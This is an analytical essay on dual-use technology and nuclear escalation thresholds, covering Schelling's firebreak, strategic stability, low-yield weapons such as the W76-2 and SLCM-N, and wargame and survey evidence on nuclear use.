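# Dual-use capabilities and the threshold for catastrophic use

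## Dual use, thresholds and strategic stability

A dual-use technology can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes with the same equipment, materials, skills or software. An enrichment plant that makes uranium fuel for reactors can also make it for bombs. A program that searches code for flaws helps both the people who repair the code and the people who want to break in. The most harmful kind of use, called severe use, is the use of a capability to cause mass casualties, carry out a strategic attack or do comparable damage. The threshold is the point at which a user moves from ordinary or limited use to severe use, and a technology lowers it by making that move easier, cheaper or less noticeable. AI developers and governments also set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A model can pass a capability threshold without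 anyone using it to do harm.

Much of the reasoning about such thresholds comes from nuclear strategists of the 1950s and 1960s. Their vocabulary still frames the debate about newer technologies, though not everyone thinks it should. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the historian Francis Gavin (2026) asks what the Cold War can teach about emerging technology and finds the concept of strategic stability less sound than its reputation suggests.

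### Three meanings of dual use

In export-control law, "dual use" usually means civilian and military use. Even nuclear explosives were once thought to have civilian uses. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Thomas Schelling (2005) recalled proposals to use them to blast new river beds in northern Russia and a bypass canal for the Nile.

Biologists and computer scientists more often use "dual use" to mean beneficial and harmful uses, neither of which has to be military. Protein-design software, for example, could help one laboratory develop a vaccine and another develop a toxin.

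Nuclear strategists use "dual-use" more narrowly, to mean that both uses are military and a system can deliver either nuclear or conventional weapons. James Acton (2019) points out in *The Weapons Making Nuclear War More Likely* that the American B-29 was built to carry conventional bombs, and one of them dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Today, China's DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead. Acton calls such missiles dual-use, but "dual-capable" is less confusing.

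An argument about one of these pairs may fail for another. The problem with the DF-26 is that an opponent can see the missile but not which warhead it carries, and may have minutes to guess. Someone running protein-design software in private sends no signal for an opponent to misread, so the concern is how much the software adds to what that person could already do. That concern does not apply to the DF-26, whose owner already has nuclear warheads and trained crews. Schelling thought the decisive objection to the canal schemes was that they would accustom the world to nuclear explosions, which could happen without an opponent misreading a signal or anyone gaining new skills.

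### The firebreak

Strategists borrowed the word "firebreak" for the line between conventional and nuclear weapons, which is clear and widely recognised and so helps both sides keep a war limited. The line does not depend on the size of the explosion. Schelling noted in the lecture that by the end of the Eisenhower administration, engineers could make a nuclear weapon with a smaller yield than the largest conventional bombs. Eisenhower said in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else".

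The classic reply is in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980), first published in 1960. Two enemies in a limited war may both want it to stay limited, but they usually cannot negotiate the limits. Each has to guess which limit the other will respect, knowing that the other is guessing too. Their guesses converge only on something that stands out from the alternatives, which Schelling called a focal point. He had run coordination games in which people managed to match one another's choices without communicating.

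Limits on the degree of use are hard to agree on without discussion because no particular level stands out. Schelling observed that poison gas went unused on the battlefields of the Second World War under a largely unspoken agreement. Both sides could understand "no gas" without explanation, but under a rule of "some gas" they would have had to decide how much, where, and against whom, and could have reached different answers in good faith. Nuclear weapons pose the same difficulty in a worse form, since they come in an almost continuous range of sizes and suit many kinds of target. A ceiling of ten kilotons is no more natural than one of five or twenty, so zero is the only number both sides would pick without discussion.

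Schelling proposed a thought experiment in which several people separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons. They can be as detailed as they like, and can define the limit by size, by target, by who may use the weapons, or by whether a warning comes first. If everyone writes the same limit, they all win a prize. Schelling predicted that people who chose simple, all-or-nothing limits would match others, and that the rest would find few or no matches. He reported no results and conceded that the experiment could not prove which limits would hold in a war.

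The Korean War is better evidence that armies respect lines of this sort. American bombers left air bases in China alone, on the understanding that Chinese bombing raids came from North Korea. According to Schelling's lecture, Chinese aircraft from Manchuria kept up that understanding by touching their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets. The stop had no military purpose. It mattered because both sides recognised the rule, and Schelling attributed the authority of any limit to that shared expectation.

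The idea that civilian use of nuclear explosives can lower the threshold for military use goes back to Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*. The book advises a government that wants more freedom to use nuclear weapons to start an early and extensive programme of moving earth with "nuclear dynamite", especially in poorer countries. For a government with the opposite aim, Schelling recommended an agreement to suspend nuclear tests, or even just a long discussion of one. By the 1970s, American arms controllers took the danger of civilian use for granted. When someone proposed generating electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in caverns, Schelling saw them reject the idea unanimously and without argument.

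He also expected the line to be fragile. Once a country had used nuclear weapons in one limited war, neither side in the next could count on the line holding. They would be fighting over both the original stakes and the new rules for nuclear use.

It is unclear how much of the long record of nuclear non-use the firebreak explains. CSBA, a defence think tank in Washington, attributes the firebreak's acceptance to the practical judgement that conventional arms could still win wars and nuclear arms could not, especially after the Soviet Union reached rough parity. On that account, fear of retaliation explains most of the restraint, and blurring the line between conventional and nuclear weapons matters less. The Soviet war in Afghanistan gives some support to Schelling's view. The Soviet Union faced a costly and humiliating defeat by an opponent with no nuclear weapons, yet Schelling could recall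 no public discussion of its using one. But he was cautious about how much the tradition of non-use explained. He called the sixty years either an achievement or stunning good fortune, and said we do not know whether the tradition could have recovered after a nuclear strike in Korea.

Some strategists think a nuclear war can stay limited. Thomas Rijntalder (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence Reconsidered*, argues that it might if the strike achieves something conventional weapons cannot, the attacker holds larger weapons in reserve, and the victim is frightened enough to change course yet convinced that no more strikes are coming. He grants that nobody can verify this empirically, and that a state which adopts such a strategy lowers the threshold for nuclear use even if its first strike stays limited.

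### Strategic stability

While the firebreak concerns wars already under way, strategic stability concerns the incentives to start a war or to arm for one. Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), a collection of essays, opens with a foreword in which Schelling explains that strategists took the word "stability" from elementary physics. An equilibrium is stable if it recovers after a disturbance.

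The disturbance they had in mind was a surprise attack. Michael Gerson's chapter in the same book recounts that American officials worried about this in 1951, even though the United States had 428 atomic weapons and the Soviet Union had 25. A larger arsenal offered no security if it could not survive a first strike. Suppose each side keeps 100 bombers on ten airfields, and one bomb can wreck an airfield. Ten bombers that get through can then disarm the enemy. A side that expects war soon has a reason to attack first, and knows that the enemy has the same reason. Keeping the weapons on submarines that nobody can find removes that reason for both sides.

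Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, told senators he was pleased that the Soviet Union was protecting its missiles from American attack, a view some of them found perverse. As Schelling retells it, McNamara reasoned that Soviet leaders could not consider attacking unless they feared that the United States might strike them first.

Gerson warns that strategic stability has never had one accepted definition. The most common definition among nuclear specialists, which New Paradigms Forum's *Restoring Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Area* quotes from a former American arms negotiator, combines crisis stability, the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first, with arms-race stability, the absence of incentives to build up a nuclear force. A buildup can still improve crisis stability, because a country that buys a large fleet of hidden submarines makes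 a first strike against itself less attractive. Washington and Moscow first agreed on the term "strategic stability" in a joint statement of 1990, and PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) describes their understanding of it as inseparable from the problem of the first strike. A crisis can strengthen the incentive to strike first, because the preparations each side makes in case of war can look like preparations to begin one. CISSM, a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland, adds that armed forces want surprise and early decisive effects in any case, which also strengthens that incentive.

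Stability in this sense does not guarantee peace, and it has drawbacks. *The Strategy of Conflict* notes that when neither side can disarm the other, small wars and limited reprisals may become less inhibited, since an all-out reply is less likely. C. Dale Walton and Colin Gray, the sceptics in Colby and Gerson's collection, add that a leader who trusts the balance may bluff and make threats, and that sometimes the other side will not back down. They also doubt that anyone can measure stability reliably at a given moment. That is a fair objection to using stability as a gauge, but it applies less to the narrower question of whether a particular weapon gives someone a new reason to shoot first.

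### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is deliberate when one side raises the level of violence on purpose and means the other to notice. In July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, President Kennedy read a memorandum in which Schelling recommended planning for this kind of escalation. Schelling argued that if nuclear weapons were used, a few should be used to signal risk, and destroying targets would be incidental. Gavin finds this hard to reconcile with Schelling's writing on stability. He quotes a later reply from Paul Nitze, a senior defence official, who said that if one side used three weapons, the other might use six, and the first would then use twelve, until somebody decided that the real advantage lay in a full first strike.

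Inadvertent escalation also begins with a deliberate act, but the side that takes it does not intend or expect it to escalate the conflict. Acton gives the example of American early-warning satellites, which detect both nuclear and conventional missiles. In a European war, Russia might attack them to stop NATO from shooting down Russian short-range conventional missiles. The United States could mistake that attack for the opening of a nuclear strike. No such attack has taken place.

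Accidental escalation starts from a fault, a false alarm or an act that nobody in authority ordered. Schelling wrote in 1960 about the dangers of "meteors, mischief, and war". In his book he considered a false alarm that puts both sides' bombers in the air, with each side taking the other's bombers as proof of a real attack. The two governments would have hours at most to arrange a withdrawal that each could verify. He therefore wanted inspectors and communications in place beforehand, so that a side not planning an attack could prove it, for example by displaying its aircraft to the other's radar.

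Different causes of escalation need different remedies. Threats may discourage deliberate escalation, but they do nothing about a faulty radar and can make inadvertent escalation worse.

### How dual use might lower a threshold

It helps to separate two quantities that arguments about thresholds tend to run together:

expected severe uses = number of conflicts or attempts × chance that each one turns severe

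A lower threshold raises the chance that a given crisis turns nuclear. If, for illustration, a century has ten crises, each with a 1 per cent chance of turning nuclear, the expected number of nuclear wars is 0.1. If a new weapon triples that chance but deters half the crises, the expected number rises to 0.15. If it deters all but two, the number falls to 0.06. A technology can therefore lower the threshold and still reduce the danger, so each of the routes below is a hypothesis with a credible alternative. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), an American think tank, complains that officials constantly hear about what might provoke an adversary to escalate but seldom about why it might hold back.

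The most direct way to lower the threshold for nuclear use is to make the weapon smaller. Leaders who would never destroy a city might consider using a weapon of much lower yield, and an essay from Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes officials and scholars who now treat such use as one more step in escalation. The rival hypothesis is that a smaller weapon makes a more believable threat, which prevents a war or ends it early. Bernard Brodie, one of the first nuclear strategists, argued in a RAND memorandum that using or threatening to use tactical nuclear weapons may often check the expansion of a war.

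A misread signal could also start a nuclear war, even if nobody wants one. An opponent might mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one and respond as if under nuclear attack. It might instead wait for the warhead to land, and Acton considers it difficult to know which it would do. Uncertainty could equally make a government hasty or careful.

In the satellite example, the risk comes from shared support systems, because a strike on one mission also damages another. The counter-argument is that sharing protects the satellites, because the United States threatens to consider a nuclear response to any attack on nuclear command and control, under a policy Acton cites, and an enemy who believes the threat will leave the satellites alone.

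If a civilian programme can be converted quickly, it brings a state close to a weapon before the state has decided to build one. Rivals may then race to arm or attack early for fear of being too late. Yet a state that could build a bomb in a few months may feel safe enough not to, and its neighbours may treat it with some of the caution they would show a nuclear power.

For individuals and small groups, the most important effect of a dual-use tool is to reduce the skill needed for catastrophic use. If a tool supplies knowledge that once took years of training, more people can attempt an attack. But the tool may help defenders as much or more, by finding software flaws or disease outbreaks sooner. Or it may make no difference, because the hard part was always getting materials, practising with them and avoiding arrest.

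Finally, cheaper or faster force could tempt governments into fights they would once have avoided and leave them less time to think once the fighting starts. But in the largest case in Schelling's lecture, stronger conventional forces may have raised the threshold for nuclear use. From 1962 the Kennedy administration pressed NATO to build up costly conventional forces so that a war in Europe need not go nuclear at once. Soviet officials denied through the 1960s that a non-nuclear war there was possible, yet spent heavily on aircraft able to drop conventional bombs. Schelling read this as arms control in all but name, since each side gave itself something to use before nuclear weapons. He inferred this from Soviet purchases that contradicted Soviet statements, but the purchases could easily have had other motives.

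## Smaller nuclear weapons and the threshold for nuclear use

Low-yield nuclear weapons are small only compared with standard strategic warheads, and the larger ones are about as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. Since the 1950s, critics have warned that governments would be too tempted to use them, while supporters have argued that they make threats more believable. Both sides largely agree about the temptation, since a threat is more believable when the government making it might carry it out. They disagree about whether a new low-yield weapon does more to change its owner's behaviour or its enemy's.

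### The weapons in dispute

In the late 1970s the dispute was about the neutron bomb, a small thermonuclear weapon that releases more of its energy as radiation and less as blast. NATO planners wanted it for stopping Soviet tanks in West Germany, because the radiation would kill the crews while the weaker blast would damage nearby towns less than an ordinary nuclear shell would. Opponents in Western Europe objected that a commander who could fire the weapon without wrecking the country he was defending would have less reason to hold back. Supporters thought this made it a better deterrent, since Soviet planners might well doubt that NATO would devastate its own territory. President Carter put off production in 1978. President Reagan ordered it in 1981, but the United States never deployed the weapons in Europe and later dismantled them.

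The American "mini-nuke" debate of the early 2000s concerned different targets. In 1993 Congress had barred research that could lead to a new warhead of less than five kilotons, and in 2003 the Bush administration persuaded it to lift the ban. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) lists the targets the administration had in mind in its 2002 nuclear review: deeply buried bunkers, stores of chemical and biological agents, and missiles or other equipment that can move. Supporters of smaller weapons argued that a hostile leader sheltering under a mountain might assume no president would use a huge bomb to reach him. He could not safely assume the same about a small bomb, they argued, and it would spare most of the civilians nearby.

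Critics answered that this would also make the weapon tempting to use, and some doubted that it would spare many civilians. Destroying a bunker deep in rock also takes a large explosion, and the bunker-buster that the administration studied was adapted from existing high-yield bombs. Congress stopped funding that study in 2005. More recently, Arms Control Today's *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request* (2026) reports a request of $91.6 million for early work on an air-delivered nuclear bunker-buster.

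Two weapons dominate the current debate, both proposed in the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear review. One is the W76-2, a low-yield version of the warhead on Trident submarine missiles. Its yield is secret, but outside analysts usually put it below ten kilotons, compared with about ninety for the standard version. The Pentagon announced its deployment in 2020. The other is the SLCM-N, a nuclear-armed cruise missile for attack submarines. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear-Armed Sea-Launched Cruise Missile (SLCM-N)* (2025), the Navy had carried a nuclear Tomahawk from the mid-1980s, took it off ships and submarines by mid-1992 and finished retiring it in 2013. The Biden administration tried to cancel the new missile in 2022, arguing that the W76-2 already met the need for it, but Congress kept funding the missile.

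By October 2026 the SLCM-N nuclear cruise missile was well into development but years from service. Vice Admiral Johnny Wolfe (2026) told a House subcommittee in *FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities* that the programme had passed its first formal milestone in December 2025, four months early. The law requires a limited number of missiles by the end of September 2032 and an initial operational capability two years later. The Vanguard USA's *SLCM-N nuclear cruise missile gets $743.6M for prototypes* reports that the Navy signed five prototype agreements worth $743.6 million in September 2026. Under these agreements, Dynetics, Raytheon and Northrop Grumman are designing missiles and two teams are building launch canisters.

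Funding has been less regular than the schedule. Naval Today's *US Navy picks Raytheon to advance development of submarine-launched missile* (2026) reports that Congress provided special funding in 2025 of $2 billion for the missile and $400 million for the warhead. The White House then requested no money for fiscal 2027. According to ExchangeMonitor's *Williams* (2026), the head of the nuclear weapons agency said that the earlier money was still paying for the project and that he expected to seek more for 2028. The House Armed Services Committee authorised $175 million anyway, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

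### The case for a limited reply

A country losing a conventional war against an American ally might fire one small nuclear weapon at an air base. If the United States can respond only with large warheads, the president has to choose between a strike that would probably bring destruction on American cities and no nuclear response at all. An attacker who expects no nuclear response may think the gamble worth taking. If the president also has a small weapon, the attacker can no longer count on that restraint, so striking first loses much of its appeal. Having the small weapon may slightly lower the American threshold for nuclear use, but it raises the threshold for the attacker, who would be the first to use nuclear weapons in this scenario.

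Reddie and Goldblum trace the idea to Paul Nitze. In 1955, when the declared policy of the United States was massive retaliation, Nitze suggested that tailored weapons would make the country less vulnerable to Soviet nuclear blackmail. Robert McNamara's doctrine of flexible response gave nuclear weapons based in Europe a similar role, and in 1974 the Schlesinger doctrine added plans for limited strikes on military targets. The strategist Matthew Kroenig has applied the reasoning to present-day Europe. He thinks the withdrawal of most American tactical weapons left Russia with options for escalation that NATO could not match.

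Supporters of the cruise missile say the weapons already in service are not enough, mostly because they may not be in the right place at the right time. Bombers must be fuelled, armed and flown from the United States, or wait at regional bases where an enemy can hit them. A submarine can stay near a crisis unseen, and Wolfe emphasised that it does so without depending on an allied host. General Anthony Cotton, then in charge of American strategic forces, reportedly wanted to be able to respond with a low-yield weapon "without visible generation", meaning without preparations an enemy would notice. Submarines carrying the W76-2 can hide too, but they are the ballistic-missile submarines that also carry the strategic force, and advocates think attack submarines would be available in more places.

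The Biden administration was not persuaded, pointing to the W76-2, air-launched cruise missiles and F-35 fighters able to carry nuclear bombs. Lloyd Austin, its defence secretary, told Congress that the cost far outweighed the marginal benefit. More than a year later, in July 2023, the Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost at $10 billion for 2023 to 2032, excluding later production and the work of fitting the missile to submarines. The administration also objected that every nuclear missile aboard a submarine takes space from conventional ones. If strong conventional forces let a government postpone nuclear use, as Schelling thought they did in Europe, a submarine carrying fewer conventional missiles has less to fire before the nuclear threshold is reached.

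The deterrent argument works only if the enemy doubts the threat of a large reply but believes the threat of a small one. An enemy who already fears a large reply gains no new reason for caution. One who takes the small weapon as a sign that Washington would avoid anything larger might even be encouraged to shoot first, because the likely retaliation now looks bearable. The argument also leaves largely open what follows if deterrence fails. Bernard Brodie, who later came to think that tactical nuclear weapons might check a war's expansion, wrote in 1955 that an unrestricted tactical war tends towards the same "utterly nihilistic result" as a strategic one. His objection applies once both sides have started firing, so it does not refute the claim that the small weapon might deter an attack in the first place.

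It is unclear from the historical record whether smaller nuclear weapons do more to deter attacks or to tempt leaders to use them. The United States has never used the nuclear Tomahawk or the W76-2 against an enemy, but that could be because the weapons deterred attacks, because no leader was tempted to use them, or because no crisis came close enough to nuclear use to test either effect.

### A wargame with and without small weapons

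Reddie and Goldblum tried to supply the missing data with an online game called SIGNAL. Three players run fictional countries on a map of hexagons for up to five rounds. They score by building towns and bases, gathering resources and keeping their territory. Green and Purple have nuclear weapons, while Orange has only conventional forces and slightly better access to resources. In each round, the players place tokens to signal where they might act and lay action cards face down. They then take turns, in random order, deciding which cards to play, and finish the round by collecting income and paying upkeep. Players may bluff. Some tried to negotiate promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and some made alliances and broke them.

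In 209 of the games, Green and Purple had only high-yield weapons, each of which permanently destroyed six hexagons. In the other 216, both also had what Reddie and Goldblum call tailored weapons: a precise low-yield weapon that destroyed a single hexagon, and an electromagnetic pulse weapon that disabled whatever stood on a hexagon. The pulse weapon made up just under 4 per cent of nuclear use, so in practice the experiment tests the effect of low-yield weapons.

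The analysis used logistic regression, which works in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A probability of 75 per cent therefore means odds of three to one, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that three. To get back from log-odds to a probability, one calculates:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Adding tailored weapons changed the log-odds of nuclear use by 0.021, with a standard error of 0.218. The estimated probability that somebody used a nuclear weapon in a game was about 73 per cent with or without them.

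This result is very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for the change in log-odds runs from about −0.41 to 0.45. If the rate without tailored weapons is held at 73 per cent, the rate with them could plausibly be anywhere from 64 to 81 per cent. The 425 games are too few to rule out an effect of about eight percentage points in either direction, and a real weapon that changed the chance of nuclear war by that much would matter enormously.

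Players also knew when the game would end, so they could strike in the last round without fear of retaliation. When Reddie and Goldblum dropped that round, the rates were about 61 per cent without tailored weapons and 66 per cent with them. The change in log-odds was 0.214 (standard error 0.202). This difference is larger and in the direction critics of small weapons would expect, but chance could easily have produced it.

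A further analysis by player instead of by game finds much the same thing, but it adds little because it appears to count each game's outcome twice, once for each nuclear-armed player. Its coefficients for any nuclear use match those of the game-level analysis, and its log-likelihood, a measure of how well the model fits, is twice as large.

Sandia National Laboratories, which helped build SIGNAL, has studied how the games unfolded as well as how they ended. *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories* (Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta, 2023) suggests that once conflict broke out, it generally escalated faster in games with tailored weapons, and that games with only high-yield weapons stayed non-nuclear for longer. It describes these results as preliminary and inconclusive. If they hold up, tailored weapons also leave less time to end a crisis before it turns nuclear, an effect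 that counting the games with any nuclear use would miss.

Even a precise finding of no difference could have meant that yield did not matter to the players, or that temptation and deterrence cancelled each other out. The game allows for deterrence, since players can decline to start a fight. But both nuclear players always had the same arsenal, so the published comparison is between games in which neither side had small weapons and games in which both did. The case for the W76-2 and the cruise missile is that they match an opponent who already has small weapons. Testing that case would require comparing games in which only one side had them with games in which both did.

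### The survey and the substitution effect

Reddie and Goldblum also surveyed 208 people about similar situations. Respondents advised the leader of a fictional state as a rival planned a military base in a neighbouring country, then as a cyberattack came from an unknown source, and finally as the rival made a nuclear threat. They could recommend any number of military, economic and diplomatic responses. For some respondents, both states had only high-yield nuclear weapons, while for the rest both also had tailored ones.

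Here the extra weapons clearly made a difference, raising the probability of recommending nuclear use from 33 per cent to 64 per cent (log-odds of −0.722 and 0.594, a change of 1.316). Recommendations of high-yield use fell from 33 per cent to 20 per cent (a change of −0.652 in the log-odds). This is a substitution effect, in which some people who would have recommended a large weapon recommended a small one when it was available.

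The figure of 1.316 comes from the results table. The article's text gives 1.136 for the same effect, apparently with two digits transposed. The table is almost certainly right, because its coefficients correspond to 34 of 104 respondents in one group and 67 of 104 in the other, and those counts reproduce the log-likelihood printed below the coefficients.

Odds and probabilities are also easy to confuse here. Reddie and Goldblum write that respondents with tailored weapons were about three times as likely to use nuclear weapons. Based on the table's figure, their odds of doing so were 3.7 times as high, but their probability was only about twice as high. The odds of recommending high-yield use fell by roughly half, and the probability by about two-fifths.

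The probabilities below come from converting the published coefficients.

| Outcome | High-yield weapons only | Tailored weapons added |
|---|---|---|
| Wargame: any nuclear use | 73% | 73% |
| Wargame: any nuclear use, final round left out | 61% | 66% |
| Survey: any nuclear option recommended | 33% | 64% |
| Survey: high-yield option recommended | 33% | 20% |
| Survey: a nuclear option ranked first | 9% | 15% |

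The survey result is statistically much stronger than anything in the wargame, but the answer format may have inflated it. Respondents with tailored weapons had three nuclear options, while the others had one. Because respondents could tick several options, those with more nuclear options were more likely to tick at least one, whatever they thought about yield. The rankings partly support this suspicion. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only respondents whose first choice was nuclear, the shares were about 9 and 15 per cent, and the difference was no longer significant. They conclude that small weapons put nuclear use "squarely on the table" even for people who would prefer another option.

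In the wargame, the use of high-yield weapons also fell when tailored weapons were available, but only by about two percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence for substitution therefore comes mainly from the survey.

### When substitution outweighs temptation

More nuclear use and less high-yield use pull the expected harm in opposite directions, and the survey figures allow a rough comparison. In the group with tailored weapons, 64.4 per cent recommended some nuclear use and 20.2 per cent recommended high-yield use. The remaining 44.2 per cent recommended only the smaller weapons. Call the chance that such a small use leads to a high-yield exchange q. Suppose, too, that every recommendation becomes an act and that every high-yield use becomes an exchange. The chance of a high-yield exchange in a crisis is then:

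with high-yield weapons only: 32.7%

with tailored weapons added: 20.2% + (44.2% × q)

The expected harm is the same with or without the extra option when q, the share of small uses that grow into large exchanges, is 12.5 divided by 44.2, or about 28 per cent. The option would reduce the expected harm if the share were lower and increase it if the share were higher.

This ignores the direct damage that small weapons do. If each small use that stays small is counted as a tenth as bad as a high-yield exchange, the break-even point falls to about 20 per cent. Sampling error matters more, because the fall in high-yield recommendations could plausibly be anything from about 1 to 24 percentage points. If the share choosing only small weapons is unchanged, the break-even point could therefore be anywhere from roughly 1 to 55 per cent.

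The sum is an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows that the disagreement depends on q, which nobody has measured. Someone who thinks a limited nuclear war would probably stay limited can accept every number in the survey and still favour small weapons, while someone who expects Nitze's progression from three weapons to six to twelve can accept the substitution effect and still oppose them.

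The questionnaire also leaves out deterrence, because it placed every respondent in a crisis. If half of small nuclear uses led to a high-yield exchange, the chance of such an exchange in each crisis would rise from about 33 to 42 per cent, and the new weapons would have to prevent about 23 per cent of crises to offset the increase. Supporters of the cruise missile would find that figure modest, while its opponents would ask how a weapon that duplicates others already in service could prevent any.

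### Public willingness to use nuclear weapons

A larger body of survey experiments tests what makes ordinary people support a nuclear strike at all. The modern series begins with *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013), which surveyed Americans about nuclear and conventional attacks and varied how well each would work. It found only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons. Support for a nuclear strike rose sharply when it was the better way to destroy an important target, which is hard to reconcile with a taboo that makes such use unthinkable.

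Respondents who opposed a strike mainly feared the precedent, since other states might one day use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. A public that judges weapons by their military usefulness will probably favor a low-yield weapon that can achieve the military objective. But using a low-yield weapon would also set a nuclear precedent, so reducing the yield does not address the most common objection.

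Later studies found that this willingness was common. In 2017 Sagan and Valentino described a hypothetical ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end quickly, saving American soldiers. About 59 per cent of Americans supported the strike, though estimates from later versions of the scenario go as low as about 33 per cent. Experiments in the United States and India, summarised in Lawfare, found support of between 37 and 54 per cent even when a foreign country carried out the attack. People were as supportive of a strike by an ally or partner as of one by their own government. NSC 68, a secret American policy paper of 1950 quoted in Schwartz (2024), had predicted that Americans would rally behind a nuclear war while many Western Europeans would doubt that it was just.

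The newest American evidence bears more closely on the size of the weapon. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 people, in which opponents of nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as the projected deaths of American troops rose. Support also increased when people could compare a smaller strike with a larger one. In these comparison experiments, people first choose between fighting on in Iran and launching a nuclear strike. They then choose again with two strikes on offer, one expected to kill 100,000 civilians and the other 2 million. Many respondents explained their choice by calling the smaller strike "better", although its expected death toll had not changed since the first question. If leaders reason in the same way, a small weapon might be most tempting when it is presented beside a large one, as it normally would be in a list of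 military options.

Ordinary polls suggest less support for nuclear use than experiments do. In 2025, 69 per cent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that the development of nuclear weapons had made the world less safe, and 35 per cent thought the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki justified. Battistelli and Farruggia (2025), in *Public opinion between rearmament and crisis of the nuclear taboo*, explain the gap by arguing that standard polls collect considered opinions about an abstract question, while experiments put people in a simulated war and draw out an emotional reaction. On that reading, neither method gives the true level of support, though a president in a real war would face a public whose state of mind was much closer to that of the experiments' participants.

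Public support for nuclear strikes does not seem to rise just because politicians talk about them. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* describes an experiment on a representative sample of Russians. Their approval of nuclear use against NATO had not changed significantly since before the invasion of Ukraine, despite years of nuclear threats from Russian officials and commentators.

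### From players and respondents to leaders

None of SIGNAL's players was in a position to start a nuclear war. They came from a university laboratory, an online marketplace for small paid tasks and other convenient sources, and they were trying to beat two strangers on points. They used nuclear weapons in almost three-quarters of their games, whereas governments have not used them in any war since 1945. Because nuclear use was so common in the game, the results reveal little about the pressures that have prevented it in real wars, and they may hide an effect that would appear if players started out with restraint closer to that of governments. The comparison between the two conditions is still informative, because random assignment means that any difference beyond chance comes from the weapons, but it does not measure the level of risk.

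The public surveys have a different gap, which is that respondents did not have to imagine retaliation against their own cities. In the experiments that Lawfare summarises, none of the targets had nuclear weapons, and in the Iranian scenario the United States was expected to win in any case. The results are therefore more relevant to the mini-nuke, which was meant for bunkers in states that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, than to the W76-2, which its supporters want in order to deter a nuclear-armed Russia.

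It is unclear whether experts would behave differently. Reddie and Goldblum found that games with more players who had education, knowledge or work experience relevant to nuclear policy differed only negligibly from games with fewer such players. Those players were not ministers or generals, but other research on political behaviour has also found little evidence of large gaps between elites and the public.

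*Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use* (Peace Research Center Prague, 2025) reports an experiment by Smetana and colleagues on British parliamentarians and on American and British policy officials, who are closer to decisions on nuclear use than the public is. The experiment varied how much of the public favoured a nuclear strike. Strong public support made participants significantly more willing to endorse first use against an opponent without nuclear weapons, and changed their beliefs about whether a national leader would actually order the strike. Public attitudes may therefore matter even though the public never decides. But endorsing a strike in a questionnaire is very different from ordering one, and the experiment did not vary the size of the weapon.

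The only direct evidence of how leaders treat small nuclear weapons is what they have done with them. American presidents had thousands of these weapons during the Cold War, including throughout the Vietnam War, and never used one. Their restraint over such a long war suggests that low yield alone is not enough to lead a government to use nuclear weapons. The record is weaker evidence against the claim that small weapons somewhat raise the risk of nuclear use in the worst crises, because there have been few such crises and a single use in any of them would have changed the record.

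## Weapons and warning systems with both nuclear and conventional roles

Observers may be unable to tell whether a dual-capable missile or aircraft is carrying a nuclear weapon. Strategists call this uncertainty warhead ambiguity, and the arguments about low-yield weapons do not account for it. Entanglement is a wider overlap, in which nuclear and conventional forces share bases, satellites, radars or communications, so that an attack on one can damage the other. Both ambiguity and entanglement could cause inadvertent escalation. Critics reply that governments have had such systems since 1945 without a nuclear war.

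### Mistakes before and after launch

A government can mistake a conventional weapon for a nuclear one (a false positive) or a nuclear weapon for a conventional one (a false negative). In *Is It a Nuke?*, Acton (2020) distinguishes mistakes made before launch from those made afterwards, and there is at least one possible historical case of each.

| | Conventional taken for nuclear | Nuclear taken for conventional |
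|---|---|---|
| Before launch | American bombers near North Korea, 2017 | Soviet cruise missiles in Cuba, 1962 |
| After launch | Norwegian research rocket seen by Russian radar, 1995 | The aircraft that bombed Hiroshima, 1945 |

Most of the public debate has been about mistakes after launch, in which a government takes an incoming conventional missile for a nuclear one and fires back before it lands. Acton thinks mistakes before launch are probably more dangerous. Once a missile is in the air, the target's leaders have minutes to choose between doing nothing and ordering a nuclear strike. Only Russia and the United States have the equipment and procedures to order one in time, though China may be moving that way. A bomber on a runway or a missile on its truck can stay in view for days or weeks. Any nuclear-armed state with basic radar can watch for such deployments, and its leaders can respond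 by raising their own alert, moving forces or attacking with conventional weapons. These are smaller steps than a nuclear strike, so leaders are more likely to take them.

False negatives, in which a state mistakes a nuclear weapon for a conventional one, also matter mainly before launch, because the mistake makes little difference once the warhead has exploded.

In the summer of 1962, the Soviet Union sent Cuba about eighty coastal-defence cruise missiles with nuclear warheads, as well as conventional cruise missiles and the ballistic missiles that set off the Cuban missile crisis. American intelligence spotted the cruise missiles, but the CIA judged all of them to be conventional. This false negative led the armed forces to seriously underestimate the island's defences in their invasion plans. If Kennedy had ordered the invasion, American troops could have come under nuclear attack from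 weapons their commanders thought were conventional.

In the same crisis, American leaders assumed, with little direct evidence, that two types of Soviet aircraft carried nuclear bombs. Acton attributes this to leaders' tendency to assume the worst when analysts cannot give them a firm answer. That tendency does not help when analysts are confident but wrong, as they were about the cruise missiles.

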